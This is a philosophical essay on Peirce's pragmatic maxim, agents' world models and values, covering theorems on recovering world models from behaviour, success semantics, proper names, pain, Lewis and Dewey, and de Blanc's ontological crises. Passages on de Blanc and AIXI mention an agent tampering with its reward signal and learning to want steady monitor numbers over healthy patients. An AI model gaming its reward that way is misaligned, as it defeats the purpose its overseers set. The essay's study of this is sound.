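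*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) holds the agent's reward fixed and requires a model to give the right long-run value to every policy. This is stricter than requiring the model to recommend the right action. *Rare* and *Common* fail it even when only deaths count, because they disagree about how bad it would be to withhold the dose. Many false models can still pass, because a model can be wrong about any feature of the world that never affects the value of any policy. An agent that plans with such a model will still act optimally.

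Their example of such a feature is the background of a picture. A patient's undetectable pain is another, for an agent rewarded only for what the monitor displays. Each policy then has the same value under *Masked* as under *Numb*, so a model can include the pain or leave it out. An anaesthetist who wants her patients not to suffer has a different reward, and for her the pain is relevant. So we can use a purpose to work out which distinctions matter to an agent only after we have said what the purpose is, and for "healthy" the purpose was what we were trying to find out.

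### Purposes about what the agent does and sees

A much larger class contains every utility function that scores finite sequences of actions and observations. An agent with such a function may want any pattern of readings on the monitor, or want to have pressed a certain button first. Two hypotheses have the same content relative to this class exactly when they make the same action-conditional predictions.

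If two hypotheses agree about what the agent would observe after every action, they give every sequence of actions and observations the same probability under every plan. Each plan therefore has the same expected score under both hypotheses, so the same plans are best under both.

For the other direction, suppose the hypotheses disagree somewhere. Take the earliest disagreement, and let p be the plan that repeats the actions leading up to it and then takes the disputed action. Let a be the first action in p, and let E be the event that the agent sees everything it saw on the way to the disagreement, followed by the disputed observation. Then E has different probabilities under the two hypotheses if the agent follows p. Call them x and y, with x > y, and pick a number c between them. Now score each sequence like this:

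- 1 if the agent starts with a, sticks to p throughout, and E happens;
- 0 if the agent starts with a and anything else happens;
- c if the agent starts with any other action.

An agent that starts with a can't do better than to follow p, because any departure from p lowers its chance of scoring 1 and gains nothing. So starting with a is worth x under the first hypothesis and y under the second, while starting with any other action is worth c under both. Since x > c > y, starting with a is better under the first hypothesis and starting with another action is better under the second. The two hypotheses therefore differ in content, as long as the agent has at least two possible first actions.

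The function amounts to a bet. On the ward with the green lights, forcing a light green gives an 80% chance of finding a healthy patient under *Lamp* and a 50% chance under *Sensor*. Suppose the agent can either force the light green and receive $1 if the patient is healthy, or leave the light alone and receive 65 cents. The bet is worth 80 cents under *Lamp* and 50 cents under *Sensor*, so the agent should take the bet if it accepts *Lamp* and the 65 cents if it accepts *Sensor*.

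Peirce's step from "every purpose" to predicted experimental phenomena is therefore valid for purposes of this kind. (If people aim only at sensible results, as he assumes, there are no other purposes.) The proof also completes Alston's comparison of the two readings of the maxim by showing that the practicalist and experimentalist readings preserve the same distinctions if purposes concern only what the agent does and sees.

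This supports Peirce's argument but counts against using purposes to separate pragmatism from verificationism. Trying to save a difference by counting only purposes that somebody is likely to have would remove distinctions rather than add any, since few people care for its own sake whether they forced a light to be green.

An agent whose own purpose belongs to this class also has an odd limitation. On a night when nobody operates, it will do and see the same things whether or not its patient has a reserve of cortisol, so its utility function has to give both cases the same score. Such an agent can want steady numbers, or want to see the patient come through an operation, but it can't want her to have a reserve that night.

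### Purposes about hidden states

The obvious remedy is to let utility functions score hidden states too. The anaesthetist can then have a function that subtracts points whenever a patient is in agony, even if nobody will ever know, so *Masked* and *Numb* again have different contents. *Idle* and *Swap*, the two hypotheses about a treatment that may reverse what happens to each patient, also differ in content if the score can depend on the hidden fact U as well as on the treatment and the outcome.

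Unfortunately, this class separates *Sound* from *Essence* just as well. Consider a function that assigns 1 if the agent presses a red button and the patient has a vital essence, 0 if it presses red and she doesn't, and 0.5 if it presses a blue button. The agent should press red according to *Essence* and blue according to *Sound*. No one could ever find out whether the patient has the essence, but the definition depends only on which action each hypothesis recommends. By the same construction, any two hypotheses that differ in any way about hidden states will differ in content.

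So the criterion no longer rules anything out, and it explains "vital essence" no better than the wish for a potion did. The formula explains "agony" no better, although people have other ways of knowing what agony is.

Peirce therefore faces a dilemma. If purposes concern only actions and observations, they preserve no more than action-conditional predictions do. If they can also concern hidden states, they preserve more, but someone has already supplied the content of those states.

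Part of the dilemma is less serious than it looks, because the purposes we use to determine what a hypothesis means don't have to include the agent's actual purpose. Bets about what the monitor would show during an operation are enough to give *Sound* and *No reserve* different contents. An agent can then want *Sound* to be true of its patient tonight, even though nobody is going to operate. What it wants is outside the class of functions about actions and observations, though the class supplies the meaning of everything it wants. This works for reserves of cortisol and for diamonds in cotton wool, but not for *Masked* and *Numb*, which make the same action-conditional predictions.

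### Assigning beliefs and desires together

Another reply is that we don't need to know an agent's desires first, because we can work out its beliefs and desires together from a large enough set of choices. The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to begin, and the statistician L. J. Savage gave the best-known version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, with a unique set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

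The uniqueness depends on an assumption about how the agent values things. Suppose a nurse will accept side effects that count as a loss of up to 1 point to protect a patient who may have no reserve. She may think there is a 10% chance that the patient has none, and count the patient's death as a loss of 10 points. Or she may think the chance is 50% and count the death as a loss of 2 points. The expected loss is 1 point in both cases, so she makes the same decisions about the dose.

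We could offer her a bet on the patient's glands to find out which it is, but the odds she accepts will reveal her probabilities only if a dollar is worth as much to her when the patient has no reserve as when the patient is sound. She might not care much about winning money on a night when her patient is in danger. Savage's axioms rule this out by making the value of a prize independent of the state of the world in which she gets it. That is reasonable for many bets, but it assumes something about what she values, which is what we were trying to find out.

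Savage's theorem also requires the agent's preferences among all possible acts, while an observer sees only which act it chooses. And *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that we may be able to assign a particular world model and utility function even to an agent that acts completely at random. Such an assignment would not show that the agent had learned anything about the world.

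For the dilemma, though, the most important point is that Savage takes a list of possible states and a list of possible consequences as given. We can use his theorem to work out how likely the nurse considers *No reserve* to be once it is on the list, but not what putting it there means. If the list mentions only observations, we are back with the first half of the dilemma, and if it mentions hidden states, we are back with the second.

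### What makes an action succeed

Ramsey also suggested a different way to derive a belief's content from conduct. In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), he considers a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if they are poisonous and not otherwise, so we can say that the chicken believes they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed this into a general theory in *Success Semantics* (1990). He proposed that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions the belief causes will fulfil the agent's desire, whatever that desire is.

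This looks promising because the condition that makes an action succeed can be a hidden state. A nurse who believes that a vial contains cortisol will inject it if she wants to protect a patient who has no reserve of it. The hormone makes the injection work, regardless of the vial's label or the liquid's appearance.

Robert Brandom objected in *Unsuccessful Semantics* (1994) that true beliefs don't guarantee success, since an action can fail because of something the agent has never thought about. The nurse may be right that the vial contains cortisol, and the injection may still fail because the needle is blocked. If the belief's content has to guarantee success, it seems the nurse must believe that the vial contains cortisol, that the needle is clear, that the ceiling will stay up, and so on without end.

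Whyte's phrase about whatever the desire may be helps a little here, and it serves the same function as Peirce's "every purpose". A blocked needle matters if the nurse wants to inject the cortisol, but not if she wants to sell the vial or pour it down the sink so that a colleague can't use it. Of all the actions the belief could contribute to, the needle matters only to some, while the presence of cortisol matters to nearly all. This doesn't fully answer Brandom, because each of those actions has its own obstacles, and we still need a principled way to set them aside. But it does suggest that we can isolate a belief's content by considering many purposes, even when considering one isn't enough.

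A worse problem for valued concepts is that success means getting what one wanted, so the theory has to explain what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another. Bertrand Russell's answer in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) was roughly that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. Ludwig Wittgenstein replied that if he wanted an apple and somebody took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, it would follow that he had wanted the punch. Whyte excludes the punch in a later paper by proposing that a desire is for what *normally* satisfies it and so reinforces the behaviour that brought it about.

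The theory can't settle whether the anaesthetist wants her patient to be free of pain or only free of *signs* of pain. She is satisfied when she sees a patient lying still with a steady pulse, and normally a patient in that condition isn't in pain. The theory could then count the undetectable pain in *Masked* as abnormal, so that she fails to get what she wants even though she feels satisfied. But in all the normal cases the patient shows no signs of pain either, so her history of satisfaction fits both desires equally well. For the same reason, the agent that learned about health from a monitor could have been learning to want healthy patients or steady numbers. We know which of these we would have wanted, but the theory was supposed to explain which one the agent wants.

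### Recovering a world model from what an agent does

All these arguments concern what conduct could reveal in principle. Richens and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, have proved a theorem about how much it does reveal when the agent pursues many goals in turn and does so fairly well. They make the following assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it has at least two actions.
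- The chance P that a given action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the length of the longest sequence.
- The agent doesn't act at random. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

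Anyone who knows what the agent would do for each goal can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is one half and the agent is perfect at goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07. For goals of depth 10,001, it is at most 0.007. If the agent is only half as successful as it could be, these bounds rise to 0.1 and 0.01.

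In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever works 80% of the time, and we tell a robot either to turn left first and then get the lever to work at most k times in a hundred pulls, or to turn right first and then get it to work more than k times. A competent robot turns right if k is 50 and left if k is 90. It switches when k is close to 80, so the switching point tells us roughly how often the lever works. As in the bet on the green light, the first action reveals which side the agent takes.

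The two examples differ in how many steps they need. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which is perfect at reaching goals in a single step, but has no skill at longer ones, need not reveal anything about these probabilities. The bet on the green light took only one step because it offered a sure 65 cents to compare with the chance of a healthy patient. A goal that the agent either reaches or misses provides no such fixed amount, so the robot has to compare one number of successes in a hundred pulls with another.

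Richens and colleagues tested what happens without the demanding assumption that the agent does well at *every* goal. They trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

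Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that the assumption is not only demanding but hopeless for most agents. If an agent considers only its current state and its goal, never acts at random, and is less than optimal, there is always some sufficiently deep goal at which it does worse than any bound one cares to set. They therefore examine one probability at a time, using only goals that depend on it, and derive a different limit on the error:

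|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P at one half, n at 100 and no failures, this is about 0.005, much better than 0.07. But the second term doesn't shrink as n grows, so the older bound is tighter for an imperfect agent with very deep goals. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices agree with it, so it tests the agent on facts the examiner already knows.

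The theorem bears on the circularity objection because it relates an agent's world model, goal and conduct. A world model and a goal determine what to do. A world model and conduct partly determine the goal, and a goal and conduct partly determine the world model. We must see the agent act in several environments to recover its goal fully, and see it pursue several goals to recover its world model fully. This is nearly what Peirce asked for with "every situation" and "every purpose".

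Varying the situation can also reveal beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) restates an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt about an agent with a single, known utility function. If the agent keeps responding almost optimally when somebody changes individual mechanisms in its environment, its responses determine an approximate causal model of only those parts of the environment that affect its utility. This is therefore another case in which a single purpose leaves out whatever is irrelevant to it. Within those parts, this theorem recovers more causal detail than the theorem about goals. If two features of a state change at the same moment, an agent may reach every goal without knowing which influences the other, but it would need to know this to cope with a change in the mechanism that connects them.

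Everything so far concerns the true probabilities, not the agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues add that if an agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is false. This version is more useful for a theory of meaning, since a nurse can have a definite belief that is false.

However, the experimenter gives the agent each goal by labeling a state to reach, and assumes that they both mean the same state by that label. This is harmless if the agent can see the world completely, but the dilemma returns if some states are hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows exactly where. The paper first extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, provided that δ is below one half, since an agent that tosses a coin between two options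 already gets half the best possible score and would reveal nothing. It then extends the theorem to worlds that the agent can see only in part, or not at all.

Even if every state looks the same to the agent, it can do well at goals about hidden states only if its choices reflect the hidden probabilities. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive. He explains that the agent uses all its knowledge in its first action, after which it can move at random and reach the goal without knowing it. But if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. Cifuentes leaves open how much one could recover from such an agent when some of the world is visible.

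Nayebi's conclusion in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) fits the first half of the dilemma. He assumes only that an agent does well on average over a range of tasks, and concludes that if it can't see the whole state, it must have a belief-like memory that supports predictions. This memory is close to the predictive representations of Littman, Sutton and Singh, which don't refer to hidden states.

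These results suggest a practical way around the circularity objection. An experimenter could first give the nurse purposes that can be stated without the word "healthy", such as winning bets about what the monitor will show after various treatments. Her choices would reveal what she expects each treatment to do. The experimenter could then watch what she does when trying to keep patients healthy, in situations where keeping the numbers steady and maintaining a reserve of cortisol require different actions. If she leaves a faulty monitor alone and treats the patient's glands, "healthy" doesn't just mean steady numbers to her.

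The same method would show that the anaesthetist expects the two drugs to produce identical patients and readings, and that she pays more for the old one anyway. We could conclude from this that she prefers the old drug, but not that she is trying to spare her patients pain, unless we had already included avoiding pain among the things she might want.

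## Particular individuals, felt qualities and final ends

At the end of the dialogue in *What Pragmatism Is*, Peirce says that his maxim gives only one kind of meaning, which he calls rational purport. He also concedes there that the maxim doesn't translate proper names or capture how things feel, and he denies that action is the highest good. But people care a great deal about particular individuals, such as their children, about feelings, such as pain, and about whatever they want for its own sake.

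### A ring and its duplicate

The questioner in the dialogue complains that a practical man means by a word the very thing he is talking about, and asks what "George Washington" means. Peirce admits that he can't offer a translation. The word "soldier" is general, and so in its way is a statue of a soldier on a village monument, in which a hundred families can each see their own uncle. A name only picks out one individual. Peirce grants that every assertion has to pick something out, but he doesn't count this as part of the assertion's rational purport.

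*Peirce on Proper Names* (Bellucci, 2021) traces this view through Peirce's career. "Bachelor" applies to anyone who is adult, unmarried and male, but no list of characteristics explains why "Napoleon" applies to Napoleon. By the 1880s Peirce held that we can indicate an individual but never fully describe it. He adopted Duns Scotus's word *haecceity*, or "thisness", for what makes a thing this one and no other, which we can experience but not put into concepts.

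Suppose a widow, Clara, wears the ring her husband gave her at their wedding. A thief makes an exact duplicate, down to the engraving and the scratches, and tries to swap them while she sleeps. Under the hypothesis *Kept*, he fails, and the duplicate is in his drawer. Under *Swapped*, he succeeds, and her own ring is in the drawer. The two rings weigh the same, resist a file equally well and would sell for the same price. If "my wedding ring" meant only a list of such effects, Clara would have lost nothing under *Swapped*.

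If Clara had known about the plot, she might have slept with her fist closed. This precaution would make no sense if she wanted only a ring of that kind, since the duplicate would do just as well. The practicalist reading can express her reason as advice: "If you want to keep your wedding ring, don't let this one out of your hand." But nobody can follow that advice without already knowing which ring "this one" refers to. Clara's conduct shows that she distinguishes between the rings, but it doesn't turn "this ring" into a general description.

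Clara might also have asked a jeweller to cut a tiny notch inside the ring. The notch would be a general feature that the duplicate lacked, but it would serve only as evidence of which ring was hers. If the thief copied the notch, she wouldn't want the copy any more than before, and if the notch wore away, the ring would still be hers.

She presumably cares about where the ring has been. Only one of the two rings was at her wedding, but "the ring from the wedding" identifies it only if we specify that the wedding was *hers*. If a distant planet contained an exact copy of the couple and the church, any description in purely general terms would fit the ring there as well. Bellucci quotes Peirce's remark that "no proposition whatever can be completely and fully expressed in general terms alone."

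Once somebody has pointed at a ring, though, the maxim can distinguish *Kept* from *Swapped*. The two hypotheses may imply different things about what a camera in the hall recorded, or about what the thief would say if the police questioned him. A detective could also trace the ring on Clara's finger back to either the church or the thief's workshop. None of these tests concerns what the ring is like now, but they are ordinary experiments, and they give the two hypotheses different contents.

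Suppose instead that the thief has died, the camera was broken, and no other trace remains. *Kept* and *Swapped* then predict the same result for every future test. The practicalist reading still distinguishes them, because if Clara wants to wear the ring from her wedding, she ought to leave this one on under *Kept* and change it under *Swapped*.

Suppose the thief's heirs offer her the ring from the drawer for $300, and she thinks *Kept* and *Swapped* equally likely. If she wants only a ring of that kind, she already has one and shouldn't buy another. If she wants the ring itself, buying the second one raises her chance of having it from one half to certainty, so she should buy it if having the ring is worth more than $600 to her. Someone who saw her pay would learn something about what "my wedding ring" means to her, provided that she doesn't simply like wearing two rings, even though neither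 of them would ever learn which ring was which.

This wish differs from the wish for a vital essence, though a follower of Peirce might call both equally empty. A vital essence never had any effect on anything, whereas only one of these rings was at the wedding. Peirce said in 1905 that whatever exists really acts on other existing things and so has an identity of its own. Clara's ring once pressed against her husband's thumb, and that event is part of the history of her ring and not the other, even though it left no mark.

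For an agent that keeps learning, names have an advantage over a concept such as "healthy". Bellucci describes three stages that Peirce thought a name normally goes through. Someone who first hears of Gordius gathers only that he was some man, and later learns that he was an adventurer, a Phrygian and a king. Once the name is familiar, these facts are information about Gordius, not part of what the name signifies. If his knots then became proverbial, people might call a skilful sailor "a Gordius", and the name would have become a common noun.

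At the middle stage, one can give up almost any belief about Gordius and still be talking about the same man. Similarly, an agent that wants to keep Clara's ring safe could discover that the ring is only gold-plated and still want the same thing. With "healthy", by contrast, it was unclear which beliefs the agent could revise while keeping its goal. But if the agent moved to the third stage, where "Clara's ring" meant any ring with that engraving, it would accept the duplicate. Even at the middle stage, the agent needs some general idea of what sort of thing it is protecting. If a jeweller melts the ring down and makes a brooch, pointing at the gold won't settle whether Clara still has her ring.

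### How much of pain remains

Peirce limited the maxim to what he called intellectual concepts, on which arguments about objective fact can depend. In 1907 he explained why this leaves out feelings. If the light that gives us the sensation of blue had always given us the sensation of red, and vice versa, our feelings would have been very different, but no argument would have been stronger or weaker. Hardness and softness do affect arguments. If a strawberry is soft and undamaged, we can infer that nobody has drawn a knife heavily across it.

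Much of the meaning of "pain" remains under this restriction. An agent could still know that burning a hand causes pain, that people with a burned hand pull it away, cry out, sleep badly and ask for relief, and that morphine usually helps. An agent that knew all such facts could run a pain clinic, probably better than an untrained person who knew from experience what a bad burn feels like.

The restriction to rational purport leaves out only how pain feels. Suppose we swap feelings as Peirce swapped colours, so that a burn feels the way a warm bath does now and a warm bath feels like a burn, while people go on avoiding fires and running baths as before. No argument about burns or baths would change, but this swap would hurt people far more than swapping colours would. An agent whose concept of pain contained only its rational purport would keep running baths for people, even though each bath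 would be agony for them.

Such a swap may be impossible. It is hard to imagine agony that people calmly seek out every evening, and if people couldn't seek it out that way, the purport contains more of the feeling than it seems to. However, patients with pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by brain damage, say that they feel pain when pricked but don't mind it, and some of them smile. If we ought to prevent the minding and not the sensation, Peirce's restriction does less harm, because minding something is closely connected to what a person would do to stop it.

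In the same 1907 manuscript, number 318, Peirce gave feeling a place in his theory of signs. He called a sign's effects on its interpreter *interpretants* and divided them into three kinds. An *emotional* interpretant is a feeling, an *energetic* one is an effort, and a *logical* one is a thought or, ultimately, a habit. *Emotional interpretants and ethical inquiry* (Rydenfelt 2015) quotes Peirce's statement that a feeling is sometimes the only proper effect a sign has, as when a piece of music conveys the composer's musical ideas. Peirce's example of an energetic interpretant is the slam of musket butts that follows the order "Ground arms!"

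A nurse who hears that a patient is in pain may wince, reach for the morphine, and from then on check on him every hour. The wince is an emotional interpretant, reaching for the morphine is an energetic one, and the habit of checking on him is a logical one, which is the only kind the maxim concerns.

The nurse's wince doesn't supply what the maxim leaves out, because it is her own feeling and she wants to prevent the patient's. If she only wanted to stop wincing, she could plug her ears. Her feelings do help her indirectly, because she once burnt her hand and so knows what sort of thing the patient is asking her to stop. But inferring his pain from hers is a judgment, not a feeling, and when his pain is undetectable, nothing she observes about him could confirm that judgment.

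A few people are born unable to feel pain. A nurse with this condition can presumably still want to spare her patients pain, although she has never felt it herself. She can want to spare them *that*, meaning whatever burns make other people feel and have never made her feel. She picks out the feeling by a connection to it and without a description, much as Clara picks out her ring. This works only if her "that" refers to the feeling and not just to the screaming, and she has to take other people's word that the feeling exists.

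Jappy (2024), in *Pragmatism, logic, and manuscript R318*, similarly compares the parade-ground order "Ground arms!" with the name "George Washington". The order applies to one occasion and the name to one man, and neither has a logical interpretant. He concludes that Peirce's pragmatism is a theory of concepts and doesn't apply to signs that work by pointing or by resemblance. If that is right, an agent can value an individual or a feeling, but it can't use the maxim to work out what it values.

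The division into three is also open to doubt. Jappy finds an inconsistency in the manuscript, where Peirce defines the action of a sign as the cooperation of a sign, its object and its interpretant, yet says that no object corresponds to the logical interpretant. Schmidt (2022), in *Peirce's evolving interpretants*, notes that Peirce tried various names for interpretants, and that scholars have long debated how this set relates to his other well-known set (immediate, dynamical and final).

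Rydenfelt sees a different use for feelings, as evidence about what to aim at. In the manuscript, a builder who wants to decorate a house beautifully imagines various decorations. He tries to reproduce the ones that please him and changes the ones that repel him. Rydenfelt suggests that we could test moral norms against feelings such as indignation, much as we test scientific theories against observations. Jean-Marie Chevalier, who commented on the paper, raised Hume's objection that we can't deduce what we ought to praise from what we feel. Rydenfelt doesn't claim that we can. He says that no single feeling justifies a norm, just as no single sensation justifies a theory.

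### The highest good

Peirce's questioner accuses him of making action the whole point of life. Peirce replies that this would destroy his doctrine, because if people lived for action alone, regardless of the thought it carried out, there would be no such thing as rational purport. He takes the highest good to be a process of evolution in which existing things increasingly embody certain general ideas, the ones we call reasonable.

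One of Peirce's own examples helps explain this. He notices that the air in his study is stuffy and opens the window. The general truth that stuffy air is unhealthy is not an object in the room, but it helped to move the window. On a larger scale, people who reflect on their conduct tend to develop peaceable habits rather than quarrelsome ones, and ideas such as justice and truth change how societies behave. Peirce thought that the process depends more and more on self-control in its higher stages.

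In *Toward a Pragmatic Conception of Practical Identity*, Colapietro sets out Peirce's account of how people come to accept an ideal. First, a certain kind of conduct strikes them as fine. Next, they try to make their ideals consistent with one another. Then they imagine what would happen if they lived up to these ideals completely, and ask whether that strikes them as fine too. In this last step, the maxim helps people work out what an ideal would lead to in practice, but not whether the result is fine.

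The maxim can't supply an end because, on the practicalist reading, it puts every possible want into an "if" clause. A doctor could use a complete account of "healthy" to cure people, and a poisoner could use it to kill them. The two could agree on every line of it, but neither could learn from it whether to be a doctor or a poisoner.

If anything, Peirce argued from the highest good to his criterion of meaning rather than the reverse, since he said that the growth of reasonableness through self-control gives pragmaticists "a sort of justification" for making meaning general. His highest good also seems to leave little room for attachments like that of Clara, the widow who will not accept an exact duplicate of her ring. Colapietro notes that, in an 1898 lecture, Peirce said the supreme commandment is to generalize until "the distinct individuals weld together".

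C. I. Lewis held that empirical facts alone can never determine what is morally obligatory. According to White (1999), in *Peirce's Summum Bonum and the Ethical Views of C. I. Lewis*, Lewis suggested in a letter that Peirce's idea of the highest good might remove some admitted defects in his own ethics. White argues that it can't. Whether the universe is becoming more orderly is an empirical question, so if an obligatory act is one that contributes to this process, empirical facts determine what is obligatory, which contradicts Lewis's view.

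### Lewis and Dewey on valuing

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), Lewis held that only the satisfaction somebody finds in experience is good in itself. Other things are good because they can lead to such satisfaction, either directly, as a painting does when somebody looks at it, or through something else, as a spade does when it helps to grow potatoes. To call a wine good is therefore to predict, in the form of Lewis's terminating judgments, that if you drink it, you will enjoy it. Value judgments of this kind are empirical, and people often get them wrong.

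John Dewey, the third of the classic American pragmatists after Peirce and James, started from what people do. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he distinguished *prizing* a thing, which means cherishing and looking after it in ways that others can observe, from *appraising* it, which means judging whether it is worth prizing given what it takes to get it and what will follow. He recalled Charles Lamb's comic story about villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down a house whenever they want more. They value the pork without considering the means, and if they did consider them, their end would change from roast pork by any means to roast pork without the loss of a house.

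So Dewey replaced the search for a final end with the search for a method of improving our value judgments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*. Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, reports that Dewey thought value judgments do not differ in method from other scientific judgments.

The main objection to Lewis is that a prediction of satisfaction doesn't tell anyone what they ought to do. For example, "If you kick that dog, you will enjoy it" may be true of some people. Morton White, to whom Lewis wrote about Peirce, argued in a 1949 article that Lewis fails to explain what makes ethical judgments normative. *A review of Morton White's criticisms concerning Clarence Irving Lewis' theory* (Sánchez García, 2017) examines that article. Lewis agreed that facts about satisfaction don't settle what is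 right, so he needed something else to settle it, which is presumably why Peirce's highest good appealed to him.

White made a similar objection to Dewey in the same article. According to *The Desired and the Desirable in Dewey's Ethics* (1963), Dewey held that a thing is desirable only if people desire it, but that their desiring it isn't enough. Roughly, the desire also has to survive an inquiry into its conditions and consequences. Yet a careful poisoner could investigate what his plan requires and what it will lead to, and still want to go ahead. Sinclair (2014), in *Dewey and White on Value, Obligation, and Practical Judgment*, explains that White thought no empirical definition of the kind Dewey offered could preserve the obligatory force of moral judgments, which is different from the familiar complaint that Dewey derived an "ought" from an "is". Sinclair considers it a mistake to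 read Dewey as offering a failed theory of obligation. That may be fair to Dewey, but the poisoner can still follow the method and keep his plan.

The two accounts also differ over which valued things they can tell apart:

| Pair | Lewis | Dewey |
|---|---|---|
| Clara's ring and the duplicate, if she could find out | different | different |
| Clara's ring and the duplicate, if nobody could find out | same | same |
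| A patient in pain and one who passes every test for pain but feels nothing | different | same |
| Real friends and a drug that gives a lonely man the same feelings | same for him | different |

Lewis can say that an exchange Clara might discover is bad for her because the discovery would hurt. Dewey can say that the exchange is bad even while she suspects nothing, because she was looking after a particular ring and has lost it. Lewis accounts for pain better than Dewey does, because he places value in the experience itself, which Peirce left out. Dewey wanted valuations that observers could check, and they can't check a feeling that makes no difference to any test.

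Dewey handles the case of the lonely man better than Lewis does. In his *Logic* (1938), Dewey held that when something is wrong with a situation, we have to change the situation, and that changing only our state of mind doesn't resolve it. Lewis has to say that the drug is as good for the man as friends would be, although the people who might have been his friends lose something.

Neither account explains why Clara would pay $300 for the second ring when nobody can ever find out which one is hers. Dewey's method gives her no inquiry to carry out. Lewis could say that she is paying for peace of mind, but her jeweller could have given her that for free by lying convincingly.

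## Carrying a value into a new world model

Clara can't tell which ring came from her wedding, but she knows what would have to be true for either one to have come from it. The agent at the bedside is in a worse position than Clara once it has learned about adrenal glands, because its goal was to bring about a state called "healthy" and its new world model has no state with that name.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, using "ontology" to mean a world model. In his example, an agent must keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent's utility function still scores arrangements of atoms, so it can't score anything the new model describes.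 Until it can, the agent can't choose a plan.

An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own observations, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximizing the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc objects that a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes we want in the world, and that the agent may tamper with it, as when someone feeds the monitor last week's readings. He wants the utility function to score states of the world, so he needs a way to translate it into the new model.

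### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state alone then fixes the probability of each observation. With O₀ as the old model and O₁ as the new one, the procedure goes like this:

1. For each action x, write the chances of moving between states as a matrix, T₀ˣ for the old model and T₁ˣ for the new one. Write the chances of each observation in each state as matrices A₀ and A₁.
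2. Look for a map φ from new states to old ones. It can be uncertain, sending a new state to "well" with probability 0.7 and to "ill" with probability 0.3.
3. Look for a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. De Blanc admits that the name is fanciful, because φ⁻¹ need not exactly undo φ.
4. Use each model to imitate the other. To forecast the effect of x in the new model, translate the state with φ, apply T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. To forecast an observation, translate with φ and apply A₀. Then do the same in the other direction.
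5. Choose the two maps that make the total error as small as possible.
6. Give each new state the average old utility of the states that φ sends it to.

He measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q). This is zero if the forecast Q equals the true distribution P, and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. The total to minimize is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

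where D adds up the divergences for all the starting states. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the matrices the wrong size. His description in words gives the version above.)

De Blanc doesn't mention Peirce, but his criterion resembles Peirce's in that it considers actions the agent never takes. Its sums run over every action available to the agent, so two states that look alike to a passive observer can still be mapped to different states in the new model.

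He tried the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the error. The best of ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square about evenly between the old second and third. Under this map, the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

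If the agent had instead wanted to stand one square short of the right end, the same map would give the new fourth square a score of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The three inner squares look exactly alike, so the agent can carry this goal over only because of what happens when it takes a step.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. His program also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves even though better maps exist. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use different time steps, or if the states are continuous.

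Another weakness is that the total counts every action and every state once, however rare. If someone split "operate" into ten kinds of operation, surgery would have ten times as much influence on what the agent ended up wanting.

### Four states in place of two

Suppose the old model has two states, *well* and *ill*, and the agent can either wait, which reveals nothing, or shine a penlight into the patient's eye. The pupil shrinks if the patient is well and doesn't if the patient is ill. The new model has four states, because a patient may have or lack this pupil reflex, and may have or lack some feature F that neither action reveals. Neither the reflex nor F changes over time.

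| State | If the agent waits | If it uses the penlight |
|---|---|---|
| *well* (old) | nothing | pupil shrinks |
| *ill* (old) | nothing | no change |
| reflex, F (new) | nothing | pupil shrinks |
| reflex, no F (new) | nothing | pupil shrinks |
| no reflex, F (new) | nothing | no change |
| no reflex, no F (new) | nothing | no change |

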